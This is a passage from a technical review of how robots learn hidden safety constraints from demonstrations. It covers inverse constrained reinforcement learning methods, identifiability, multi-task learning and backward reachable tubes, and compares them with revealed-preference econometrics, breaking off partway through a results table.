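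3. It estimates the reward of each imagined path, including what the robot could go on to earn afterwards, and compares it with the predicted reward of the expert's own actions.
4. It keeps the paths that would have earned more, and trains a second network to label them as violations. The same network must also fit the KKT conditions on the expert's recordings.

Zhang and colleagues prove a more exact form of the argument about the lion on the bridge. If the expert's path is the best one permitted, any alternative that earns more must break the constraint at some point. Otherwise, the expert could have done better by following the alternative and then continuing in the best permitted way. The proof assumes perfect predictions, but the imperfect ones worked well in practice. Across five simulated robots, at least 92% of the paths the learner kept contained a violation.

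The learner has to predict several steps ahead because some violations take time to develop. For example, a two-legged "half-cheetah" robot must not go too far backwards. None of its predicted paths broke this rule at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last.

#### Mazes and walking robots

Zhang and colleagues first tested their method in four mazes with forbidden regions of different shapes. They compared it with ICSDICE, which learns constraints from fixed recordings, and SMODICE, an imitation method that they adapted to produce a map of forbidden states. Both of these methods also received 7,000 recorded steps that could include violations.

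To score each map, the researchers marked the 15% of the maze that the method rated most suspect. They then divided the area that was both marked and truly forbidden by the area that was either. A perfect map scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE. A planner using the Counterfactual KKT maps spent between 4% and 9% of the time in forbidden regions, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. The planner itself caused part of this, since it sometimes clipped corners even when it had the true map.

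The harder tests used simulated walking robots. The expert recordings contained about 50,000 steps, and the rivals had another 200,000 steps from agents that might break the rules. The table shows the average number of steps in violation out of 1,000:

| Robot and hidden rule | ICSDICE | SMODICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant", limited speed | 87.5 | 86.8 | 2.8 |
| Ant, limited joint movement | 82.3 | 124.2 | 15.3 |
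| One-legged hopper, limited foot angle | 110.6 | 82.9 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, limited backward travel | 83.0 | 313.1 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker, limited speed | 170.1 | 37.6 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT beat ICSDICE on every task, with less data. SMODICE did better on the walker, but its robot earned much less reward. The results for the half-cheetah and the walker varied a lot between training runs, and both robots still broke the rule often enough to be unsafe in a real building. The researchers kept unsafe data away from the network that learned the constraint, but used it afterwards to train the robots' final policies so that the comparison with the other methods would be fair.

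Zhang and colleagues removed each source of evidence in turn, and the two reduced versions of the learner failed in opposite ways. With only the imagined paths, the learner ranked states well by how suspect they were, but it rejected every state in the background recordings, including the safe ones. Three of its robots rarely broke rules because they did very little. With only the KKT conditions, the learner was too permissive on four of the five tasks, and on four it was little or no better than chance at telling safe states from unsafe ones. The expert's recordings help to locate the boundary, but the learner also needs examples from the other side of it to tell which side is safe.

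All of this relies on knowing the reward, and in particular its slope. When the researchers replaced the reward with a neural network trained only to predict its value, the half-cheetah spent 133.5 steps in violation. Also training the network to match the slope reduced this to 51.1 steps, but an engineer who didn't know the reward would have no true slopes to train on.

### Rules about order

The constraints described so far apply to each step separately, but many norms depend on what has already happened. A robot that must wait until a light turns green cannot follow that rule from its position alone, and neither can a guest who must not start eating until the host does.

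*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns rules of this kind, written in *temporal logic*, a formal language that adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One of its rules for a robot in a simulated room is, in plain English, "always stay at least 0.2 away from red regions, and stay at least 0.25 away from blue ones until you come within 0.08 of a green one".

The learner uses the same two-part loop, but it can't adjust a formula gradually as it would a neural network, so Cho and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of simple formulas, then repeatedly swaps parts between them, changes parts at random and keeps the highest-scoring formulas. A formula scores zero if any expert demonstration violates it. Otherwise, its score is the share of the learner's earlier paths that it rules out, minus a penalty for length.

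The policy update also has to change, because the robot's current position doesn't show whether it has already visited a green region. Cho and colleagues add a record of progress through the formula to the robot's state. They also spread the penalty for a violation over the whole path, so that the robot gets feedback along the way rather than only at the end.

They tested the method on two navigation tasks, on wiping a surface with a roller, and on pushing a thin peg into a shallow hole with a gripper. The navigation tasks used 20 demonstrations and the others used 100. They compared it with other methods, including Anwar and colleagues' method, a later one that learns a shared constraint from several tasks, and two that imitate experts by dividing behaviour into stages.

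The new method had the lowest violation rate on every task. In new environments, such as larger rooms and steeper holes, every other method broke the true rule in more than 85% of attempts, except for an imitation method on the wiping task, where its roller often got stuck at the start.

Cho and colleagues' own robots also failed often in some environments, breaking the rule in 63.3% of attempts in the new peg environments. However, an attempt counted as a failure if it broke the rule for even one step, and most breaches were very small. Many of the failures occurred because the policies didn't fully obey the learned formula. To check the formulas separately, the researchers took one learned formula from each task and looked only at paths that obeyed it. On average, 7.8% of those paths broke the true rule. For the rule about coloured regions, the learned distances were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081,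 and only 1.3% of the paths broke the true rule.

The researchers then used the peg rule on a real robot arm. The demonstrations had used holes tilted by at most 10 degrees. After about four hours of practice on each new hole, the arm inserted the peg at tilts of 90, 60 and −25 degrees while keeping it in steady contact with the hole.

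## When a learned constraint is the true one

Cho and colleagues wrote the true rules themselves, so they could compare the learned rules with them. An engineer who wants a robot to learn a hospital's unwritten rules has no true rules to compare with, and needs to know in advance whether demonstrations can identify the right constraint. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard, because many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume that the learner knows the reward, but even then several constraints may fit.

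### How rewards and constraints trade off

Suppose a robot learns its rounds by watching a hospital porter deliver parcels to the west wing. The porter always takes the back corridor, which takes 4 minutes, and never the lobby. If the learner treats a constraint as a price, as in the parking example, it assumes that the porter maximizes

r − λc,

where r is the reward (here, minus the number of minutes), c is the cost of breaking the rule and λ is the multiplier. The porter's choices depend only on this total. If the porter treats the lobby as though it took 5 minutes, it may really take 5 minutes with no rule against it, or 2 minutes with a penalty worth 3. The learner can't separate λ from c either, because a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3 gives the same penalty as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1.

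A learner who knows r can attribute the rest of the total to the rule, but any mistake about the reward then turns into a mistake about the rule. Even if the demonstrations fixed the total exactly,

inferred λc = true λc + (assumed r − true r).

Suppose crowds slow the lobby route to 5 minutes, but the learner relies on a floor plan and assumes 2. It infers a 3-minute penalty although there is no rule. The opposite mistake can hide a real rule. If the hospital bans parcels from the atrium, but the learner wrongly estimates that the atrium is slow, it can explain why the porter avoids the atrium without inferring a rule. The robot may then start using the atrium once somebody corrects the floor plan.

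Yang and Sibai point out a similar problem with their safety filter, which compares the expert with a reference controller instead of a reward. If the expert departs from the controller's path for reasons unrelated to safety, the learner counts the places the expert skipped as unsafe, so the filter forbids too much.

### Known constraints, unknown rewards

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and must infer the reward.

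Some ambiguity remains even when there are no constraints. Give every state s an arbitrary number η(s), and add

η(s) − γ × (the expected η of the next state)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. This change, known as *potential shaping*, makes no difference to which policy is best, because whatever a robot pays on entering a state it gets back on leaving. Suppose γ is 0.9, and η is 10 for a storeroom and 0 everywhere else. Entering the storeroom costs 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving it one step later earns 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry.

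Earlier researchers had shown that potential shaping is the only ambiguity in the inferred reward if the expert follows the maximum entropy model and faces no constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a binding constraint adds further ambiguity. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a constraint, it would take the better action 88% of the time, but a rule caps this at 75%. An observer who knows about the cap can infer only that the rewards differ by at least 1.1, the difference that would produce 75% without any cap. A difference of 2 or 200 would lead to the same behaviour. An observer who ignores the cap infers a difference of exactly 1.1, and wrongly predicts that the agent will stay at 75% if somebody removes the cap.

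Potential shaping causes problems when the learned reward is used in a new environment. Suppose the storeroom is behind the left-hand door and a ward is behind the right-hand one, and builders swap the two rooms. The learned reward still subtracts 9 for going left, although that now leads to the ward. The robot can enter the storeroom through the right-hand door without a penalty and still receive 10 for leaving. It will therefore make detours to visit the storeroom, even though nobody cares whether it goes there.

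Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study experts whose choices are random in roughly the way the maximum entropy model assumes. They prove that a learner can rely on its learned reward under any small change in how actions affect states, combined with any change in the constraint's limits, only if it has recovered the expert's reward up to an added constant, which never matters. One way to meet this condition is to restrict the candidate rewards so that no two differ by potential shaping, the cost of a constraint, or a mixture of these. The demonstrations then identify the reward exactly.

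They tested this on a grid of 36 cells, where the expert earned rewards in two cells and could spend only about 2% of its time in each of two restricted areas. Some learners considered rewards only in the 20 cells around the edge, which meets the condition, while others considered rewards in every cell, which doesn't. The table shows how far each learner's policy fell short of the best possible score under the expert's true reward:

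| Learner | Cells that might carry a reward | Shortfall with the constraints in force | Shortfall after lifting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the constraints into account | Edge only | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Takes the constraints into account | All | Almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the constraints | Edge only | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints | All | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The learner in the last row was flexible enough to model the expert's caution as a dislike of certain cells. It did fairly well while the constraints applied, but worst of all once they were removed.

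### Learning from several tasks

Most constraint-learning methods are given the reward or assume it is known. Even then, demonstrations of a single task provide little evidence about places the expert had no reason to visit, so a method may ban everything the expert didn't do.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, get round this by watching experts perform several tasks that have different known rewards but share a constraint. They give the example of a kitchen, where a helper shouldn't break plates whether the job is making toast or washing up. For the hospital, suppose the routes take these times and the porter always picks the fastest one permitted:

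| Route | To the west wing | To the east wing |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Back corridor | 4 minutes (taken) | 5 minutes |
| Atrium | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Basement | 6 minutes | 3 minutes (taken) |

The trips to the west wing show that the back corridor is permitted and that the lobby, which is faster, is not. They show nothing about the atrium or the basement, so four rules fit. The trips to the east wing leave only one of these rules, because they give the porter a reason to use the basement and a reason to use the atrium. The porter uses the basement, which shows that it is permitted, and avoids the atrium, which shows that it is not.

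Real problems need many more tasks. For soft constraints, where a rule can attach a different cost to each action in each state, Kim and colleagues give conditions that guarantee a unique answer up to scale. The learner needs as many expert policies as there are state–action pairs, which would be 144 for a grid of 36 cells with four actions. Without the constraint, each expert could get a higher reward. Each must also have some chance of taking every action, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'.

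Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding and unnecessary, because a robot needs to know the constraint only in the situations it will encounter in its work. They prove a weaker guarantee. Given enough tasks drawn at random from the same source as the robot's future tasks, the learner can find a constraint under which the robot is, on average, nearly as safe as the experts and collects nearly as much reward. In their bound, going from a thousand candidate constraints to a million less than doubles the number of tasks required, but halving the tolerated error quadruples it.

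They tested the idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze of 100 cells, 36 of them walls. The robot could physically pass through the walls, but the experts never did. Each of ten tasks had a different goal in the right-hand column. The published maps, which round the learner's output to "wall" or "open", give these totals:

| How the learner used the data | Walls found, out of 36 | Open cells marked as walls, out of 64 |
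|---|---|---|
| One task only | 36 | 15 |
| Average of ten maps, one per task | 36 | 16 |
| A wall wherever any of the ten maps has one | 36 | 33 |
| All ten tasks together | 36 | 0 |

The false walls in the first row cover seven of the ten goals, so a robot that obeyed this map could not do most of the jobs. Combining finished maps didn't help, because each learner had already banned cells that only the other experts visited. When one learner is trained on all the data, a visit by any expert shows that a cell is open.

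A learner can find the true constraint from one task if it is given enough information about the rule's form. In another test, Kim and colleagues restricted the candidate constraints to simple limits on the robot's speed, and the learner converged on the true limit of 0.75. When they added random noise to the expert's movements, the learner no longer found the exact limit, but its policy was still as safe as the expert's and earned more reward.

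### Safe behaviour when the rewards are unknown

A hospital might have recordings of many porters without knowing what each was trying to do. For such cases, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, look for behaviour that must be safe whatever the constraint is, instead of trying to find the true constraint.

Their method describes each policy by averages, such as the seconds a porter spends in the lobby and the number of ward doors they open per trip. It assumes the hidden rules cap weighted sums of these averages, with unknown weights and caps. Suppose one porter averages 20 seconds in the lobby and opens no doors, and another spends no time in the lobby and averages 4 doors. A robot that copies each of them on half its trips averages 10 seconds and 2 doors. If both porters stay under every cap, so does the robot, because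 each of its weighted sums is halfway between theirs. The same holds for any mixture of any number of rule-following porters, even inefficient ones, and for any other policy with the same averages as such a mixture.

Lindner and colleagues prove that no policy outside this set can be guaranteed safe without more assumptions. For any such policy, some combination of rewards and constraints would make every porter's behaviour optimal and the new policy unsafe. This applies even to a robot that spends 5 seconds in the lobby and opens one door, which may seem more careful than either porter. The learner cannot rule out that the hospital expects porters to watch the building for at least 20 seconds per trip, and counts each ward door they open as 5 seconds in the lobby. Both porters would then score exactly 20, and the robot only 10.

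The guarantee depends on choosing the right features. If average speed were the only feature, a robot that alternated between crawling and racing could have the same average as a steady porter, and the method would classify it as safe.

Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues answer by showing that the expected loss from this restriction shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate, provided that rewards are weighted sums of the features and the porters' unknown rewards come from the same distribution as the robot's future ones. The true safe set is a shape with flat sides, and for any such reward one of its corners is optimal. Each porter who acts optimally reveals a corner, and the robot will not need the corners that no porter ever reveals. But there may be a great many corners, on the order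 of 10,000 with ten constraints and eight features.

In grid and driving simulations, Lindner and colleagues' method learned constraints that the robot could safely use in new tasks and environments. Methods that inferred rewards often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies.

### Whether ordinary reward inference is enough

Lindner and colleagues also prove that a learner can't always replace a shared constraint with a shared penalty, even if it knows the rewards. Suppose a robot may use the lobby on at most half its trips. On deliveries of post, the lobby saves 1 minute, so a penalty below 1 minute sends the robot through the lobby every time and a penalty above 1 never does. At exactly 1 minute the robot doesn't mind which way it goes, so half the trips is one of many policies it might adopt. On deliveries of blood the lobby saves 3 minutes, and the penalty would have to be 3. No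 single penalty suits both jobs, just as no single parking charge could replace the two-hour limit on both ordinary days and market days. (Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the multiplier differ between tasks.)

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that a penalty is nevertheless a good way to *learn* a constraint. The usual method nests three searches, for a cost c, a multiplier λ and a policy. But if the learner considers every positive multiple of each candidate cost, the search for λ is redundant, because tripling c has the same effect as tripling λ. The paper proves that searching only for a cost and a policy then solves the same problem. This two-level search is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner keeps the known reward fixed and infers only what to subtract from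 it.

Hugessen and colleagues compared this approach with Anwar and colleagues' method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. Even with the basic version, the robots broke the rules less often and earned at least comparable rewards. An improved version was significantly better on all four statistics for reward and on three of four for violations. The most useful change was a penalty for assigning any cost to the expert's own steps. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the two methods trained their policies with different algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that theirs is always better.

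In the shortcut and detour example, an inferred penalty stopped working once the detour became less attractive. They reply that the robot should treat the learned c as a constraint in the new task and calculate a new multiplier, rather than keep the penalty at its old size. In the hospital, the robot would use the same cost for the lobby on both jobs, with a multiplier three times as large for blood as for post. It would still need to know the cap. For a hard constraint the cap is zero, so any positive cost is too much, but for other constraints somebody has to supply a number on the same scale as c.

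This method still requires a known reward. If the learner starts with the wrong travel times, it subtracts the wrong amount and infers the wrong rule.

### Failures and states that lead to them

The learned constraint may also differ from the expert's in a way that no amount of data from the same robot can fix. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *failure set*, where something has already gone wrong, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also includes every state from which the robot can no longer guarantee avoiding failure. Yang and Sibai's safety filter relies on the proof in this paper.

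Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The failure set contains only the states in which the car has hit the wall. The tube also contains every state in which the car is travelling at this speed less than 25 metres from the wall, and at lower speeds this distance is shorter.

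An expert who never hits the wall also never enters the tube, because entering it would lead to a crash. "Don't hit the wall" and "don't enter the tube" therefore have the same best policies, and no demonstration by such an expert can show which rule they had in mind.

The second step shows that the usual learning loop ends up with the tube. In the first round, the learner has no constraint and keeps some randomness, so it visits every state sometimes. An ideal classifier then scores each state by

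log(how often the learner visits it / how often the expert does).

This score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert visits every state outside the tube, the infinite scores mark out the tube exactly. Real experts don't visit that many states, so the learner may also ban safe states that they never visited. Demonstrations of many tasks reduce this problem.

Qadri and colleagues checked the result by simulating two cars with a round obstacle, one with strong control over its speed and steering and one with weak control. Random pushes disturbed both cars. The researchers applied Kim and colleagues' algorithm to about 200 demonstrated journeys. The learned constraints resembled the tubes they had calculated separately, and the weaker car's constraint was larger. They suggest that other researchers overlooked the difference between the tube and the failure set because they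 often test on agile robots, which can turn or stop so quickly that the tube is hardly bigger.

The tube depends on the robot as well as the obstacle. A car whose brakes are half as strong needs 50 metres to stop from the same speed. If an engineer gives the constraint learned from that car to the car with good brakes, the second car will keep twice the distance it needs, and may find no permitted route in a narrow street. If the car with weak brakes is given the other car's constraint, it might be allowed to be 30 metres from the wall, where it is already certain to crash. It stays safe only if it plans ahead using its own braking distance. Qadri and colleagues show that even then it may be too cautious, because it has to avoid the states in the other car's tube and any state from which it would inevitably enter them.

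An observer can misread human rules in the same way. Suppose a newcomer notices that colleagues with a nine o'clock meeting always leave home by half past eight. The rule is to be on time, and the journey takes half an hour. Being at home at 8.31 breaks no rule, but it makes lateness certain, so everyone who complies has left by then. If a faster train cuts the journey to ten minutes, a newcomer who inferred "leave by half past eight" will still leave twenty minutes earlier than necessary.

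Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning a constraint under each of several sets of dynamics and keeping only the states forbidden under all of them. For the two cars at 20 metres per second, positions between 25 and 50 metres from the wall would no longer be forbidden, and adding cars with better brakes would shrink the forbidden set further towards the wall itself.

### Comparison with econometrics

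These results have close counterparts in the econometric work described earlier:

| In econometrics | In constraint learning |
|---|---|
| A preference shifter, such as the distance to a clinic | Tasks with different rewards |
| A choice-set shifter, such as a clinic's caseload | The same task under different rules or in different environments |
| The trivial norm, which forbids everything the person didn't choose | A constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't visit |

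Agarwal and Somaini needed both shifters because they knew neither what patients wanted nor which clinics would take them. A learner that knows the reward can often learn the constraints from varied tasks alone, as the learner in the hospital did. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had to infer the reward, and suggest using several experts who face different dynamics and constraints, which amounts to adding a choice-set shifter.

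Knowing the reward also makes the trivial norm easier to narrow down. Yamamori showed that when the observer knows nothing about preferences, another norm nearly always fits too, and the alternatives can imply opposite preferences. If the porter's preferences are known, the possible norms lie between two limits. The norm must forbid every route the porter would have liked better, and it may forbid any other route the porter didn't take. Each new task can raise the lower limit or reduce the upper one, and in the hospital two tasks were enough to make the limits meet.

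The parallel is imperfect. An engineer who assigns the tasks doesn't have to argue, as Agarwal and Somaini did, that the variation is unrelated to people's hidden characteristics. But knowing the reward is a much stronger assumption than having a preference shifter. Agarwal and Somaini assumed that distance affects where patients want to go, and then estimated how much patients liked each clinic, whereas Kim and colleagues' learner needs the complete reward for every task from the start. A porter may also care about things nobody assigned, such as avoiding a talkative receptionist.

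Econometricians also expect people to face different constraints and estimate how common each one is. Multi-task methods usually rely on the assumption that all the experts share the same constraint. If half the porters think the lobby is off limits and the other half have never heard of the rule, an econometric model can in principle be used to estimate the split, but pooling the demonstrations will give the result that the lobby is open to everyone.

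A change of environment is a less clean choice-set shifter for a robot than a full clinic is for a patient. A full clinic is supposed to affect only whether it accepts the patient. But a faster hospital lift changes how long each route takes, and so which one the porter would prefer. It also changes which states make a late delivery inevitable. The learner may then infer different constraints before and after the lift is replaced, even though the hospital's rules have not changed.

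## How much data, and what kind

In the hospital example, one delivery task left four rules possible, and a second task reduced them to one. Another thousand trips to the west wing would not have done the same, because a porter going there has no reason to use the atrium. How much an observer learns from an unused option depends on how tempting it was and how often people passed it up.

### What silence is worth

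A tin of biscuits and a pile of old trade magazines lie on the reception desk in the newcomer's office. Over a month, the newcomer sees 60 different colleagues walk past, and nobody takes anything. Both the biscuits and the magazines might be for visitors only.

Let q be the probability that a colleague walking past would take a biscuit if the office allowed it. Without a ban, the probability that n colleagues in a row leave the tin alone is (1 − q)^n. With a ban that everyone obeys, it is 1. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the odds of a ban by the ratio of these probabilities:

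odds of a ban afterwards = odds beforehand × 1/(1 − q)^n.

If one colleague in 20 would take a biscuit when there was no ban, seeing all 60 abstain multiplies the odds of a ban by about 22. If only one in a thousand would take a magazine, the same observation multiplies the odds by 1.06. If the newcomer starts by giving each ban a 20% chance, the month's evidence raises it to 84% for the biscuits and 21% for the magazines.

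| Chance of taking the item if allowed | Factor after 60 people | People needed for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About a billion billion | 7 |
| 5% | 22 | 90 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1.06 | 4,603 |

The newcomer can use the formula only if they know roughly how tempting the biscuits are. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody in the office likes them. Then the probability of an untouched tin is at least a half even without a ban, so the factor can never exceed 2, however many people walk past. The same limit applies if half of all colleagues never eat biscuits and the newcomer watches a single colleague 60 times. To find out how tempting the biscuits are, the newcomer could put a similar tin in the staff kitchen, where no rule applies, and count how many biscuits disappear.

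Similar arithmetic shows how many demonstrations a learner needs before it can treat an unvisited place as one that experts avoid. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers the chance that N demonstrations miss at least one of the S places an expert sometimes visits. This chance is at most S(1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a single demonstration includes the least visited of these places. With 100 places and a p of 5%, about 150 demonstrations bring the chance below 5%. With the same 100 places and a p of 0.1%, the learner needs about 7,600 demonstrations.

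### When passing a consistency test means something

If almost anyone would pass a consistency test, a shopper's passing it is also weak evidence. The usual comparison is with people who choose at random. According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), Becker considered such consumers in 1962, and Bronars examined how often they would fail revealed-preference tests in 1987. A test's *power* is the share of random choosers who fail it.

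If people who maximize a preference always pass a consistency test, and a share p of random choosers also pass, then a pass multiplies the odds that someone is maximizing rather than choosing at random by 1/p. Judging by Andreoni and Miller's simulated random givers, a pass in their experiment multiplied those odds by about 4.5 with eight budgets and 20 with eleven.

A test has power only if the budgets cross, so that each includes some bundles the other doesn't. Suppose a shopper spends £12 in both May and June. Sugar costs £3 per kg and flour £4 in May, and the prices swap in June. She violates GARP, the axiom that rules out cycles of revealed preference, only if in each month she buys a bundle that would have cost less in the other. In May, those are the bundles with less than 12/7 kg of sugar. She could buy up to 4 kg, so they make up 3/7 of her options. The same fraction applies in June,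 so a shopper who chooses at random fails with probability 3/7 × 3/7, or about 18%.

If she has £20 in June instead, she can afford every May bundle with money to spare, and she could not have afforded any of her June options in May, so she will pass the test whatever she buys. Records in which incomes grow quickly while relative prices barely change have this weakness.

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that power also falls sharply as the number of goods grows. In their example with two goods, 82% of random choices pass, as with the £12 budgets. Adding a third good raises this to 95%. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share that passes approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added, as long as relative prices keep varying but never become extreme.

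The reason is that every cycle needs at least one unusual bundle, which the shopper could also have afforded on another occasion when prices, relative to her budget, were higher on average. This is possible only if she spent heavily on the few goods that were cheaper on that other occasion. Someone who picks at random from many goods usually spreads the money too evenly for this to happen, much as a hundred coin tosses rarely give 80 heads.

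To get realistic prices, Crawford and Tian used nearly a million grocery purchases by 2,100 households in Denver between 1993 and 1995. With ten weekly shops, more than 90% of random choices pass the test once there are nine goods, and more than 95% once there are eleven. Even with 50 weekly shops, 95% pass once there are 20 goods. With 24 goods and ten shops, 99.96% pass, so a pass multiplies the odds against random choice by only 1.0004.

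Economists can recover some power by assuming more. If they assume that the 24 goods fall into six groups of four, and that the shopper's ranking within each group doesn't depend on what she buys from the others, at most 7% of random choices pass. But a shopper may fail this stricter test only because the assumption about groups is wrong for her.

Experimenters can choose the budgets, but a design that seems sensible may make it easier for random choices to pass the test. One such design sets each new budget so that the participant can just afford the previous bundle. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with ten goods and 20 budgets, 97% of random choices pass under this design, compared with 77% when the experimenter draws budgets at random. An extreme set of prices can move the next budget so far that the two budgets barely cross.

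Power can also vary within one study. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) examines whether people make several decisions together or one at a time. Random choices pass one of its tests 43% of the time and another only 0.05%. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* points out that each household in grocery records faces its own budgets, so the power differs from one household to the next, and a household with a better consistency score may just have had an easier test.

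Later measures are meant to allow for this. Selten's *predictive success* subtracts the share of random choices that pass a theory's test from the share of real people who pass it. A theory whose test 90% of people pass scores only 0.08 if 82% of random choices also pass, whereas one whose test 60% of people pass scores 0.55 if only 5% of random choices do.

Uniformly random choice may also be an unrealistic comparison, so some researchers build artificial participants by resampling real participants' choices. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) used both methods. On its budgets, 99.9% of random choosers violated GARP. Of the artificial participants built from human choices, between 95.4% and 99.8% violated it, depending on the type of decision. Of those built from the answers of GPT, a language model, only 7.9% to 26.3% did, probably because GPT's answers were so alike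 that mixing them rarely created a contradiction.

### What a finite record can teach

Even a powerful test shows only whether some preference fits. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, ask when an observer can find the right one. In their model, Alice offers Bob one pair of options after another and records which he takes. They prove that the preferences that fit his answers all converge to the same one under three main conditions:

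- The candidate preferences are *locally strict*. If Bob likes x at least as much as y, then there are options as close as you like to x and y for which his preference is strict. This excludes indifference across a whole range of options.
- The set of candidates is *closed*, so a sequence of candidates cannot converge to a preference outside the set.
- Alice's questions are *exhaustive*. Her options come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she eventually compares every two options that she uses.

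If Bob chooses by one of the candidate preferences, the estimates converge to it.

The closed-set condition is easy to overlook. Suppose Bob can receive any amount from £0 to £1 and always prefers more, but Alice never offers him £0. His answers also fit a preference that ranks £0 as highly as £1, falls steeply for tiny sums and then rises again. The fall could lie below the smallest amount Alice has offered, however small that is. Unless the candidate preferences are restricted, she will never learn how Bob ranks £0.

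Chambers and colleagues also allow Bob to make mistakes, as long as he is more likely than not to take the option he prefers. Alice then picks the candidate that disagrees with the fewest of his answers. For sufficiently simple sets of candidates, the number of questions she needs grows no faster than

(1/r²) × ln(1/δ),

where δ is the chance of failure she will accept. The number r is the smallest drop in expected agreement with Bob's answers if Alice settles on a preference too far from his. Halving r quadruples the bound, whereas cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% less than doubles it. As with the biscuits, what matters most is how differently Bob would behave if the rival explanation were true.

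"Sufficiently simple" here means that the set of candidates has a finite *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*. This is the largest number of questions for which every possible pattern of answers matches at least one candidate. Chambers and colleagues report that Basu and Echenique found that it is finite for several standard models of choice under uncertainty.

If an observer knows only that a car park has a single time limit, some candidate rules permit a given length of stay and others forbid it, but none permits a longer stay while forbidding a shorter one, so the VC dimension is 1. If a rule may forbid any combination of 50 acts, the candidates include every pattern of permitted and forbidden acts, and the dimension is 50. The observer then learns nothing about one act from seeing what people do about the other 49.

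However, if Bob obeys a permanent ban, Alice's estimates will at best converge to the as-if preference that ranks forbidden options last, so convergence doesn't solve the problem of hidden rules.

#### Missing menus

Theorists usually characterize the models of limited attention and rationalization described earlier by assuming that the observer has seen a choice from every menu. This assumption becomes harder to meet as the number of options grows. Four options give 11 menus of two or more options, and Manzini and Mariotti could show participants all of them. Ten options give 1,013 such menus, of which the students in Freer and Nosratabadi's study saw 20.

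de Clippel and Rozen show that checking only the available menus can lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the data fit a theory. Suppose a shop sells tea, coffee, cocoa and juice, and a customer buys tea. The shop then withdraws coffee and cocoa together, and the customer switches to juice. Under an attention filter, removing products the customer hadn't noticed would have changed nothing. So the customer must have noticed coffee or cocoa, and must like tea better than at least one of them.

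If other purchases reveal that the customer prefers both coffee and cocoa to tea, no attention filter can explain the record. But comparing only menus that differ by one product reveals no contradiction, because the shop never withdrew coffee or cocoa alone. A valid test must check whether the customer could have made choices from the missing menus that fit the theory.

### How many demonstrations machines use

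The number of demonstrations a machine needs depends mostly on how much engineers specify in advance. When Zhang and colleagues specified the form of a constraint and left one number to be learned, their learner used a single expert trajectory, from which it also had to learn how the robot moves. It recovered a quadcopter's limit of 64 exactly and estimated a half-cheetah's limit of −3 as −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same limit of −3, it estimated −2.05, perhaps because that robot's demonstration was further from optimal. Their main method, which was not given the form, used the 50,000 recorded steps described earlier.

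Engineers rarely know beforehand how many demonstrations will be enough. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to find out. Its learner estimates what share of people would judge a path safe, and uses a lower bound that the true share exceeds with the required confidence. If nine demonstrations each counted fully in a path's favour, and none against, the lower bound at 90% confidence would be 79%. With 99 such demonstrations, it would rise to 98%.

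A learner with few demonstrations infers a very strict constraint, and a robot that obeys it earns little reward. The engineer sets a target reward and keeps collecting demonstrations until the robot reaches it. In a simulation of a walking robot, the learner earned more reward with 200 demonstrations than with 100, and more still with 300, while its violation rate eventually fell below the 20% that the chosen confidence level allowed.

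### Choosing the next demonstration

An engineer who can ask for demonstrations doesn't have to wait for a useful one. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, developed a method that chooses where each new journey should start and end. It works in rounds:

1. The learner finds the points where existing demonstrations press against the unknown constraint, meaning that the constraint is binding there. It uses them to fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and a measure of uncertainty at every point.
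2. It draws several plausible constraints from this model. On the boundary of each, it finds the point where the model is least certain.
3. It picks a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted journey should brush against the boundary there.
4. The demonstrator makes the journey, and the learner adds it to the data.

The boundary might bulge towards the demonstrator or curve away, so the learner picks one pair of start and goal points to suit each case.

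Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing the start and goal points at random. They then checked how often each learner correctly classified points in space as safe or unsafe:

| Simulated task | Active choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
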